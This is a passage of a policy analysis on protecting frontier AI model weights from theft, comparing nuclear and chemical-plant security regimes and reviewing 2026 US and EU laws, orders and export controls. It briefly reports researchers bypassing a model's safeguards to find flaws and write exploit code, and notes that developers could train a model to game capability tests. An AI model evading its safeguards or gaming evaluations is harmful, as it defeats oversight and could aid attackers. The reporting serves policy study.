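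A security requirement can prescribe either a measure or an outcome. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would make the university wall off part of an open campus, whereas a rule requiring a secure site would let it control access to the one building. Rules that prescribe measures are easier for companies to follow and for inspectors to check, but a company may complete the list without thinking about what an attacker would do. Rules that prescribe outcomes need inspectors who can judge whether a company's plan would work. This is seriously difficult for model weights, since RAND's own experts disagreed about which measures would stop a state attacker.

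Both kinds of rule go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. AI guidance that old would predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The evidence on verification is the most useful for judging the state AI laws. In the early years of the medical-records rules, the health department relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until auditors examined a sample in 2019. Some of the contractors in the sample did not have multifactor login, which RAND places at SL1, the lowest of its security levels. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract. Self-assessment failed in both cases, but California and New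 York still accept AI developers' own accounts of their security.

Outside checks can fail too. Researchers tested the scanning tools that examine businesses handling payment cards and found that some tools missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws received certificates.

Regulators rarely use their harshest penalties. Most give a company a deadline to fix the problem and save punishment for serious or repeated violations. This suits security, where the aim is to fix weaknesses, but it works only if the company could lose something it values. A nuclear operator has a strong reason to comply because it cannot run a reactor without a licence, whereas a company that does not depend on classified government work can avoid the security rules by giving up that work.

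### Nuclear plants

Arnold thinks an AI laboratory resembles a private nuclear facility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each plant a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers its guards must be able to defeat. RAND's security levels similarly describe the attackers a laboratory should stop. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC made the plants prepare for a larger attacking force, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*.

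Inspectors then test the guards by staging attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. The NRC carried out 184 security inspections in 2023, including 18 of these exercises, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024). A staged attack can expose problems that wouldn't appear in a written plan, such as a guard who doesn't know what to do or a door that doesn't lock. Mitch and colleagues suggest that testers from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), who already help defence contractors without charge, could similarly attack an AI laboratory's systems and report the results to its regulator.

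Standards that rise after an attack can fall again as people forget it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of nuclear safety rules, argues that this is now happening. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document records an instruction to revise the oversight process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The revision may sensibly remove unneeded requirements or dangerously weaken security, and outsiders who cannot see the threat assessments will find it hard to tell which.

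The nuclear comparison also fits Arnold's argument less well than it first appears. Since 1967, federal regulation 10 CFR 50.13 has excused reactor owners from designing their plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. Private guards must hold off terrorists and saboteurs, while the government defends the plant against other states. Soldiers cannot protect an AI developer from foreign hackers in the same way, so the developer needs stronger defences of its own. But requiring private companies to stop the most capable states would demand more of them than the United States has demanded of its reactor owners.

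### Chemical plants

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security launched the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them near people's homes. About 45,000 facilities in the United States handled hazardous chemicals in 2023, and the department classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Each high-risk facility had to plan how it would meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access, staff vetting and cybersecurity. Inspectors from CISA, part of the department, were supposed to check each site against its plan every two years and could order the owner to correct any failings.

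For years the government did little to carry out the programme. By the end of 2011 officials had not approved any of the more than 4,000 plans that plants had submitted for protecting their chemicals, The Washington Times (2012) reported. In 2014 Republican staff of a Senate committee found that the government had inspected almost none of the plants it considered high-risk, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

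From 2013 the department improved how it identified high-risk plants, partly by checking what plants reported about themselves, according to HSToday's *DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability*. In the programme's last months, inspectors were visiting about 160 sites a month, and more than a third of the visits found gaps in security, according to CISA figures in Murray's *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023). That is a high rate for a programme in its sixteenth year, and it suggests that a single audit is not enough. Plants change their stock and staff, and a fence that was adequate for one chemical may not be adequate for the next.

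Congress then let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, CISA notes, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the bill in the Senate. He objected that the rules duplicated other agencies' work and favoured large companies that could afford compliance officers, as Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced* reports. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) quotes a speech in which he pointed out that companies had to insure their plants before the government got involved. An insurer has good reason to care about an expensive plant, but it cares about the neighbours only as far as the company would have to compensate them. Insurance has the same weakness as a safeguard against the theft of an AI model.

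The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* explains that chemical facility owners may now drop any security measures that other laws do not require. They can still run credit checks on new staff, but they cannot search the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month against it. GAO found that this vetting cost about $500,000 a year and covered about 500,000 people when it ended, or roughly a dollar per person per year. Companies and CISA officials both told GAO that losing the vetting was the most serious effect of the program's lapse.

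The benefit of the vetting is harder to estimate. Four months after the lapse, Murray wrote that CISA would probably have identified a suspected terrorist in that time. The agency's numbers do not quite support this. The vetting had found "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties in about eight years. If the total was close to ten, the chance of finding at least one in any four months was only about one in three. Even so, a dollar per person vetted is a low price for finding someone with possible terrorist ties in charge of dangerous chemicals once a year.

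Nobody knows whether an attack has become more likely. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of the lapse, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. It offers voluntary help instead, but the staff available for chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and it has stopped most on-site assessments. In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA restore vetting as a voluntary service, but the Department of Homeland Security did not agree.

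Congress could avoid this problem by writing an AI security law with no expiry date. A laboratory that must order special chips and shielded buildings years in advance would hesitate to do so for a rule that one senator might end. Murray says chemical companies valued a long-term programme because they could plan their security budgets around it. Some also told CISA that ending the programme posed a significant risk to the industry.

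### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketch four ways of strengthening security at AI developers and rate each one.

| Option | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by statute | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
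| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. None of the four schemes exists in the form the study describes, and there was too little data even to rank the regimes that do exist. The study is also not entirely consistent, since a second table rates the burden of industry certification as moderate. The order is plausible, because a rule that binds every company will usually achieve more and impose a greater burden than one that companies can ignore. But the ratings don't measure how large these differences are, which someone choosing between the first two options would need to know.

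Under the first option, a new institute in the Department of Commerce would sort developers by the computing power they used in training. Those that used more than 10²⁶ operations would have to show that they could defend their models against nation-states, and government testers would attack their systems. Companies would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. The institute could halt training, and a company that left a critical failure unrepaired could owe $10 million plus $5 million a day, or $510 million after 100 days. The study suggests capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. The cap would be $10 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $1 billion for one with $50 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

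The second option would work through federal purchasing. A developer whose model handled personnel or financial data would need to meet roughly SL1 to SL3, and one whose model analysed top-secret intelligence would need to meet the equivalent of SL5. An accredited outside assessor would check compliance. This would close a gap in current practice. Agencies can already use models such as Claude through approved cloud services, but the developer's own research systems do not have to meet the full set of controls, so a spy could alter the model during training without attacking the approved cloud.

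The third option is an industry consortium that writes standards, accredits auditors and publishes a list of certified models. Developers know their own systems best, so they might choose better measures than officials would. But the consortium would have to keep its standards low enough for companies to join, and its main sanction would be to publicly expel a company. The electricity industry had such a body, and that body asked Congress for legal powers because too many companies ignored it.

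Under the last option, companies choose their own security measures, and the government offers them resources only it has, such as classified warnings, skilled testers and staff vetting. Several people told Mitch and colleagues that current efforts are disappointing because the government's information is not always useful and companies have to deal with too many agencies. A single point of contact and more security clearances for laboratory staff might help, whichever other option Congress chose.

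### What current laws and bills require

The closest existing counterpart to authorisation for federal use is section 1513 of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls it "an important first". U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, and then to change the purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it. The strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for computers that handle matters such as intelligence and military command.

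Section 1513 therefore requires a level of protection. It applies to model weights, source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms" used to build a system, so it also covers the algorithmic insights that the California and New York laws leave out.

The Pentagon's framework covers only systems that the department acquires and their components, so a developer could keep a more powerful research model under weaker protection. It also applies only to companies that want the Pentagon's business. The secretary had to send Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the framework. Congress also told the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security risks, and that instruction could justify either strict or mild rules.

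The European Union has come closest to setting a general standard by statute. Article 55 of its AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The duty took effect in August 2025, and from August 2026 the act allowed fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

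A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. A company that signs must name the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside criminals who do not work for a state, which is roughly what SL3 covers. The company must also consider other likely attackers, but the code does not explicitly require it to be able to stop a foreign intelligence service. The code lists measures such as an inventory of every place where the weights are stored, background checks on people who can reach them, and outside security reviews, but companies may use different measures that achieve the same aims.

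The code also covers thefts that California's SB 53 overlooks, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights, within five days even if nobody has been hurt. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused but is still subject to the AI Act.

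Illinois's disclosure law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California's law requires no such outside check. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can establish only that the framework is accurate, so a company with poor defences could pass every year if it described them honestly.

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is meant to combine a standard with outside auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says that the bill's duties, which include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, would vary with the developer's size. Licensed private bodies, called independent verification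 organisations, would examine the developers.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, says the bill would hold developers and verifiers to a single standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". This standard sets a required level of safety, though a vague one, and its effect on theft would depend on whether verifiers treated a stolen model as a catastrophic risk. Developers would choose among competing verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient to win customers. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable, which discourages leniency. But a theft may stay hidden for years, so the government might not discover in time which verifiers had been careless.

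Even Fathom wants the bill strengthened so that the government can make a company close a gap early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This matters particularly for security, because a copied file may cause no visible danger until it is too late to recover it.

The FRONTIER Act would also replace state frontier-safety laws, including those of Illinois, according to Trahan's office. If Congress passed it before 2028, Illinois might never receive its first audit. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Congress had not passed the Act by early December. If the Act does not pass before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

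Two other House bills from the summer are narrower. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers dangerous capabilities as well as thefts, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), but it sets no level of security. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to certain developers, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). It does set a technical requirement, a shutdown switch, but the switch would not help once someone has stolen a copy of a model.

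| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires for security |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Law since December 2025 | A level of protection, for Pentagon contractors, once the department writes the rules |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | An "adequate" level, with insiders and non-state attackers as the minimum under the code |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | A description, which an independent auditor checks |
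| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, which may or may not cover theft |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not passed | Reports only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | The ability to shut systems down |
| Executive order of June 2026 | In effect | Nothing compulsory; it gives the government voluntary access to models |

No American law yet requires every frontier developer to meet a set level of security, though the next Congress might pass one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But some incoming committee leaders were already resisting a special AI panel that might take over their work. According to Saxena, Liccardo sees disclosure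 and outside audits as the measures that could advance quickly, because both large developers and safety advocates support them. That makes a law like Illinois's more likely in the short term than one like the EU's.

### Disclosing security without helping thieves

An audit does little to reassure the public if its result is secret, but a full account of a laboratory's defences would help spies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found a workable compromise. Since 2005 the law has required it to report to Congress every year on its security inspections, and it publishes an unclassified version of the report (NRC, 2022).

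The published reports give totals and severity levels. RadWaste Monitor described one that covered 242 inspections and 138 findings, of which 136 were in the least serious categories. The NRC did not say what the other two were. The report let the public see that most plants were doing well and that two of the problems were more serious, without showing attackers where a plant was vulnerable.

This works less well for frontier AI because there are so few companies. A spy would learn little about any one nuclear site from a report of "two serious findings" among dozens, but the same report on five AI laboratories would leave only a few possible targets. Mitch and colleagues propose publishing an annual summary without names and separately naming companies that broke the rules. Naming a company is a useful punishment, but it can also lead attackers to a weakness that still exists, so the regulator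 should wait until the company has fixed it. The health department's public list of medical-data breaches, which officials and journalists call the "wall of shame", avoids much of this danger because it records breaches that have already happened.

A sensible division would depend on how directly each fact helps someone to break in:

| Information | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| The standard a company must meet, and whether an independent auditor says it does | Everyone |
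| How many faults inspectors found, how serious they were and how long repairs took | Everyone, after the repairs |
| A theft or a credible attempt | The regulator and investigators at once; the public when it will not obstruct them |
| Network plans, alarm settings and unrepaired faults | Auditors and inspectors, preferably on the company's premises and without taking copies |
| Intelligence on who is attacking and how | Officials, auditors and company staff with security clearances |

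Even the disclosure in the first row carries some risk, since a poor rating attracts spies. A common minimum security standard would reduce this risk and make disclosure more useful. When every developer has to meet the same demanding level, a spy learns almost nothing from a statement that one of them has done so.

Too much secrecy can also be harmful. GAO told the Department of Homeland Security to share more of its chemical-security information with first responders, according to HSToday, because firefighters who don't know what is in a burning warehouse may die. For AI, the equivalent of first responders would be the companies and agencies whose networks someone could attack using a stolen model.

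Congress faced a similar conflict in 1999. Under the Clean Air Act, chemical plants had to estimate how far a toxic cloud or explosion would reach in the worst case, and how many people lived within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to publish these estimates online so that neighbours could press for safer plants. The FBI objected that terrorists could search them for the plant where an attack would kill the most people.

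In August 1999 Congress exempted the scenarios from public-records requests for a year while the government weighed the danger against the benefits. It also made most plants hold a public meeting to explain the risk to their neighbours. The Justice Department concluded that posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of an attack, and in August 2000 the government settled on reading rooms, where anyone could read the scenarios on paper for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country and for any plant near their home or work. Visitors could take notes but not make photocopies.

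The arrangement relied on reading rooms slowing terrorists much more than worried neighbours. A neighbour wanted to know about one plant, while a terrorist choosing a target wanted to compare thousands. Reading rooms would hardly slow a spy interested in frontier AI, who could read every leading developer's files in an afternoon.

The chemical plants' worst-case scenarios also described what an attack could do rather than how to carry it out. Similarly, an AI developer's published test results show how dangerous a stolen model would be but not how to steal it. People living near chemical plants could do little to protect themselves from a toxic cloud except move away or campaign. Owners of computer networks have more to gain from knowing what AI models can do, because they can repair their software before an attack. The case for publishing the danger is therefore stronger for AI than it was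 for chemical plants, and the case for keeping the defences secret is at least as strong.

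## Treating AI laboratories as strategic assets

A law can require a company to guard its models well without making the state help. Arnold wants the state to share the work, and objects that AI laboratories operate like ordinary technology companies when the government should treat them as "strategic national assets". In 2026 the US government began to treat frontier models as a matter of national security, but it put more effort into deciding who could use them than into preventing their theft.

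### What makes something a strategic asset

A strategic asset is something whose loss or misuse would harm the nation enough that the state helps protect it. The prospect of serious harm is not sufficient by itself. The government vets the staff of the contractors that build nuclear weapons and pays for their fences, but it does neither for a large supermarket chain, even though the whole country would suffer if the chain's warehouses stopped working for a month.

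Three other policies overlap with this one, and a government can adopt any of them without the rest.

| Policy | What the state does | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Sets how well the company must guard its models, and may check | Ownership, the work of guarding, and the choice of what to build and sell |
| Licensing | Decides whether the company may train, use or release a model | Ownership, and its other decisions within the terms of the licence |
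| Strategic-asset status | Helps to guard the models, and may decide what has to stay secret | Ownership, and its choice of customers as far as secrecy allows |
| Nationalisation | Owns and runs the laboratory | Nothing |

A typical American nuclear plant comes under the first three. A private company owns it and needs a federal licence to run it, its guards must meet a security standard, and the government is responsible for dealing with an attack by another country.

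An argument for one of these policies may not support another. The danger that a spy will copy a model is a good reason for the state to help vet engineers, but not a reason for it to choose which banks may buy a subscription.

The word "asset" can also suggest control over access, since a government with a strategic oil reserve both guards the oil and decides who gets it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes President Trump's executive order of June 2026 as framing AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A developer that accepts the government's help with security may find that the government also expects a say in who its customers are.

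### Arnold's three tiers

Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated, apart from minimal public disclosure, perhaps enough for civil society groups to monitor them. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be transparent and carry out safety evaluations. The state would also enforce secrecy for the models' most sensitive parts, such as weights and new algorithms.

He wants rules close to the military's for high-risk models. The government would audit the data centres and create a new system for classifying the models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting and security clearances, followed by continuous training and programmes for spotting insiders who might turn against the company. A White House task force of independent computer scientists, security officials and laboratory executives would decide each model's tier, although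 the executives, who would know the most about the models, would also have the most to lose from a strict decision.

Arnold describes the government as a co-investor in private laboratories. He stops short of nationalisation, writing that a full "Manhattan Project-like program" may not be necessary. He also proposes no licence for releasing models, but his secrecy rules might have the same effect. If the state secret is the file of weights, a company could keep the file in a guarded data centre and go on selling access to the model. If the secret is the model itself, only people with clearances could use it, and the company would lose almost all its customers. Arnold does not say which he means. The difference matters because he would sort models partly by their ability to plan and act on their own, and developers now sell models with these abilities.

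As a first step, he supports the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency's AI Security Center write a "playbook" on protecting sensitive AI systems. The playbook would give companies advice from people who know how state hackers work, but would not by itself require anyone to follow that advice.

### The comparison with nuclear and biological sites

Arnold supports his scheme by comparing AI laboratories with private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories. But no lawful private bioweapons laboratory exists, because the United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969 and an international treaty has banned such weapons since 1975. The nearest lawful equivalent is a laboratory that studies dangerous germs to develop vaccines and treatments.

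| | Civilian nuclear plants | Laboratories with dangerous germs | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Mostly private companies | Governments, universities and companies | Private companies |
| Number in the United States | A little over 50 sites | More than 200 registered organisations | A handful of companies, using many data centres |
| What a thief takes | Heavy, radioactive material that the owner can miss | A vial, from which the thief can grow more | A copy of a file, while the original stays in place |
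| Civilian use | Customers buy electricity and never handle the fuel | Patients benefit from the research and never handle the germs | Customers use the model itself |
| Foreign staff | Plants can employ them after background checks | Laboratories can employ most of them after a federal check | Companies recruit worldwide, with no general federal check |

Nuclear plants give Arnold some support on ownership, because they show that a company can stay private while the state takes an interest in its guards. The small number of frontier developers also helps his case, because the government could vet the key staff of five companies more easily than those of 200. But a model on sale runs in many places. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services among the ways to use the model, so the sites that need guarding probably include data centres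 that Anthropic does not own.

An AI developer's files are easy to copy, unlike nuclear material, which weakens the nuclear comparison. Weighing and counting material, among the best nuclear methods for detecting theft, have no use in an AI laboratory because the files look the same after they are stolen. Pathogens are a closer match, since one stolen vial can be enough to grow more. Easy copying also strengthens Arnold's case for preventing theft.

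Civilian use is the largest difference. A power company can keep its fuel away from customers and still sell them electricity, but an AI developer makes money by letting customers use the dangerous technology itself. The Congressional Research Service compares frontier models to sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, which have civilian and military uses and whose export many countries control under the Wassenaar Arrangement. That comparison suits a product with millions of customers better than Arnold's does. It also leads to a different policy, because export controls mainly restrict who may receive a technology.

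Arnold's proposal is stricter about foreign staff than the rules at the facilities he uses for comparison. Only US citizens can get full American security clearances, so his highest tier would exclude most foreign researchers. Civilian nuclear plants and germ laboratories are not required to be this strict. The closer precedent is nuclear weapons design, which is government work with no customers among the public.

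*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, makes the same comparisons but recommends a more open scheme. Government scientists, health officials and security agencies would define hazard levels for AI and publish them within six months. The levels would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for germ laboratories. Examiners would work inside the companies, as Pentagon staff already do at weapons factories. The requirements for the highest biosafety level are public, so the comparison with dangerous sites supports published rules at least as well as it supports state secrecy.

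### Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create the classified tests of hacking ability that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to identify "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer, since the partners get the model first. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and a still earlier one reportedly would have made the vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day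 government access to frontier models*.

The order states that nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing or permits for AI models. That wording limits only the section on frontier models and does not affect any power over technology that the government already had under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

The order's opening policy statement includes protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries. The order doesn't require developers to protect their weights, but it does require safeguards for any model a company shares with the government.

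The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals with theft more directly. Dated 5 June, it gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. Officials may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, join in practice attacks, improve data-centre security, and support research that companies could not do alone. They must also help counter distillation.

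This is much of the help Arnold asked for, without the orders. RAND's researchers rated such voluntary help the weakest of their four options, but a company that already wants better security would gain a lot from it, because it cannot check job applicants against intelligence files itself.

Most of NSPM-11 concerns the government's own use of AI. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or stop them from using it. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though exceptions can last up to a year.

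The background to NSPM-11 was a dispute with Anthropic. News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) explains that the company had refused to let its models power autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it normally uses for contractors with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. NSPM-11 therefore treats AI as a strategic asset both by offering companies help with guarding their models and by trying to stop companies from withholding them.

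### The order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners looking for weaknesses in their own systems.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either of two models to a foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed controls. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned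 of curbs on top AI models* carries the account by Bloomberg News, which saw a copy of the letter.

The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence.

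Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China had got into Mythos and might distil it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this fear, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company. Fear of distillation would justify a quick shutdown better than the Amazon report does, though outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

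Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a first group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. For those weeks the government was in effect licensing a commercial AI model, although the president had disclaimed any new power to do so in an order of 2 June.

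### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder form of control before its model went on sale. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that the company would, at the government's request, first release the model to a small group of trusted partners and tell officials who they were. OpenAI's tests did not put the model in the company's highest risk category for hacking, but OpenAI conceded that tests cannot cover every way of using a model.

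Accounts differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI's announcement mentions only that it told the government which partners were participating. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", a remark first reported by The Information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that Altman publicly accepted extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The restriction lasted about two weeks. OpenAI agreed to it as a short-term step and wrote that it should not become the default.

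The permanent framework was due on 1 August. A White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

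Meanwhile, the administration presented its policy as light-touch. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called this corporate "self-policing".

### Protection from theft or control of access

| Action | Effect on who can use a model | Effect on theft |
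|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Officials may see a model first and help choose its early users | Names theft as a concern but gives developers no duty to prevent it |
| NSPM-11 | Armed forces and spy agencies get the newest models, on terms meant to stop suppliers withdrawing them | Offers vetting, intelligence and technical help to willing companies |
| Export-control order | Two models went dark for all customers | Kept foreign staff and customers away from two models for under three weeks |
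| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | A small group had the model for about two weeks | Gave fewer people the chance to distil it |

Only one paragraph of NSPM-11 directly addressed the theft of models and know-how, and it did not bind companies. The export-control order offered limited protection against spies by barring foreign employees from the two models. It would have denied access to someone like Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, but the files he copied from Google described chips and software, which the order did not cover. It also would not have stopped hackers or an American employee paid by a foreign government.

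Controls on access address misuse by customers, a real risk given that a state-backed group has already used a Claude model for attacks. But they do not show whether the state can help a laboratory keep its weights safe, as Arnold claims. That depends on what officials and companies have done under NSPM-11, and any results are not public.

### The securitisation critique

Security scholars call it "securitisation" when leaders recast an issue as a threat to survival, so urgent that a small group may take exceptional measures outside ordinary politics. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that this is happening to frontier AI. It accepts that some of the technology deserves attention from security officials, but objects that a few people now decide who may use a model, when and on what terms, by rules nobody else can see.

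The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents from developers and test their models under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, a published law. A government therefore does not need secret powers to examine models before it knows whether they are dangerous. RUSI also fears that excitement about the most advanced models will distract organisations from more routine protections, such as proper login controls and resistance to phishing. Laboratories also need these protections in place before they consider military-grade security.

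### Unpublished criteria and missing reports

The most practical objection to the American system is that developers cannot predict whether its rules apply to them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the government publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review but keep the tests classified, following the example of export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that required a licence but kept its assessment methods secret.

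Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model to do well or badly on a test it had seen. Exam boards handle the same problem by publishing the syllabus but not the questions. The comparison with encryption is imperfect, though. Anyone can check the key length of a product, whereas a developer has to test a model to find out how well it can hack, and its results may differ from the NSA's. Letting developers consult officials during training, as the executive order does, would make an unexpected result from the NSA less likely.

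De Mooy also wants a firm time limit. The order allows "up to thirty days", but the release of GPT-5.6 left it unclear when that period begins and what happens when it ends. She would let the developer release its model when the period ended, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their reasons. However, an understaffed agency could then let a dangerous model through before finishing its review. Regulators do fall behind, as the federal approval of cloud services has shown. A short extension with a judge's consent would be safer than automatic release, and would still stop officials from holding a model indefinitely.

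The public now has less information about the tests. Days after the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders had been able to compare those assessments with the companies' own system cards. De Mooy suggests publishing annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, along with summaries for Congress and prompt public notice of any restriction. People could then judge the process, but they would learn little about any particular model. To replace the lost reports, the government would have to publish a version of each assessment with the dangerous details removed.

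### Politics and power

Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. It then received an order carrying criminal penalties over a flaw it considered minor, while OpenAI received a request.

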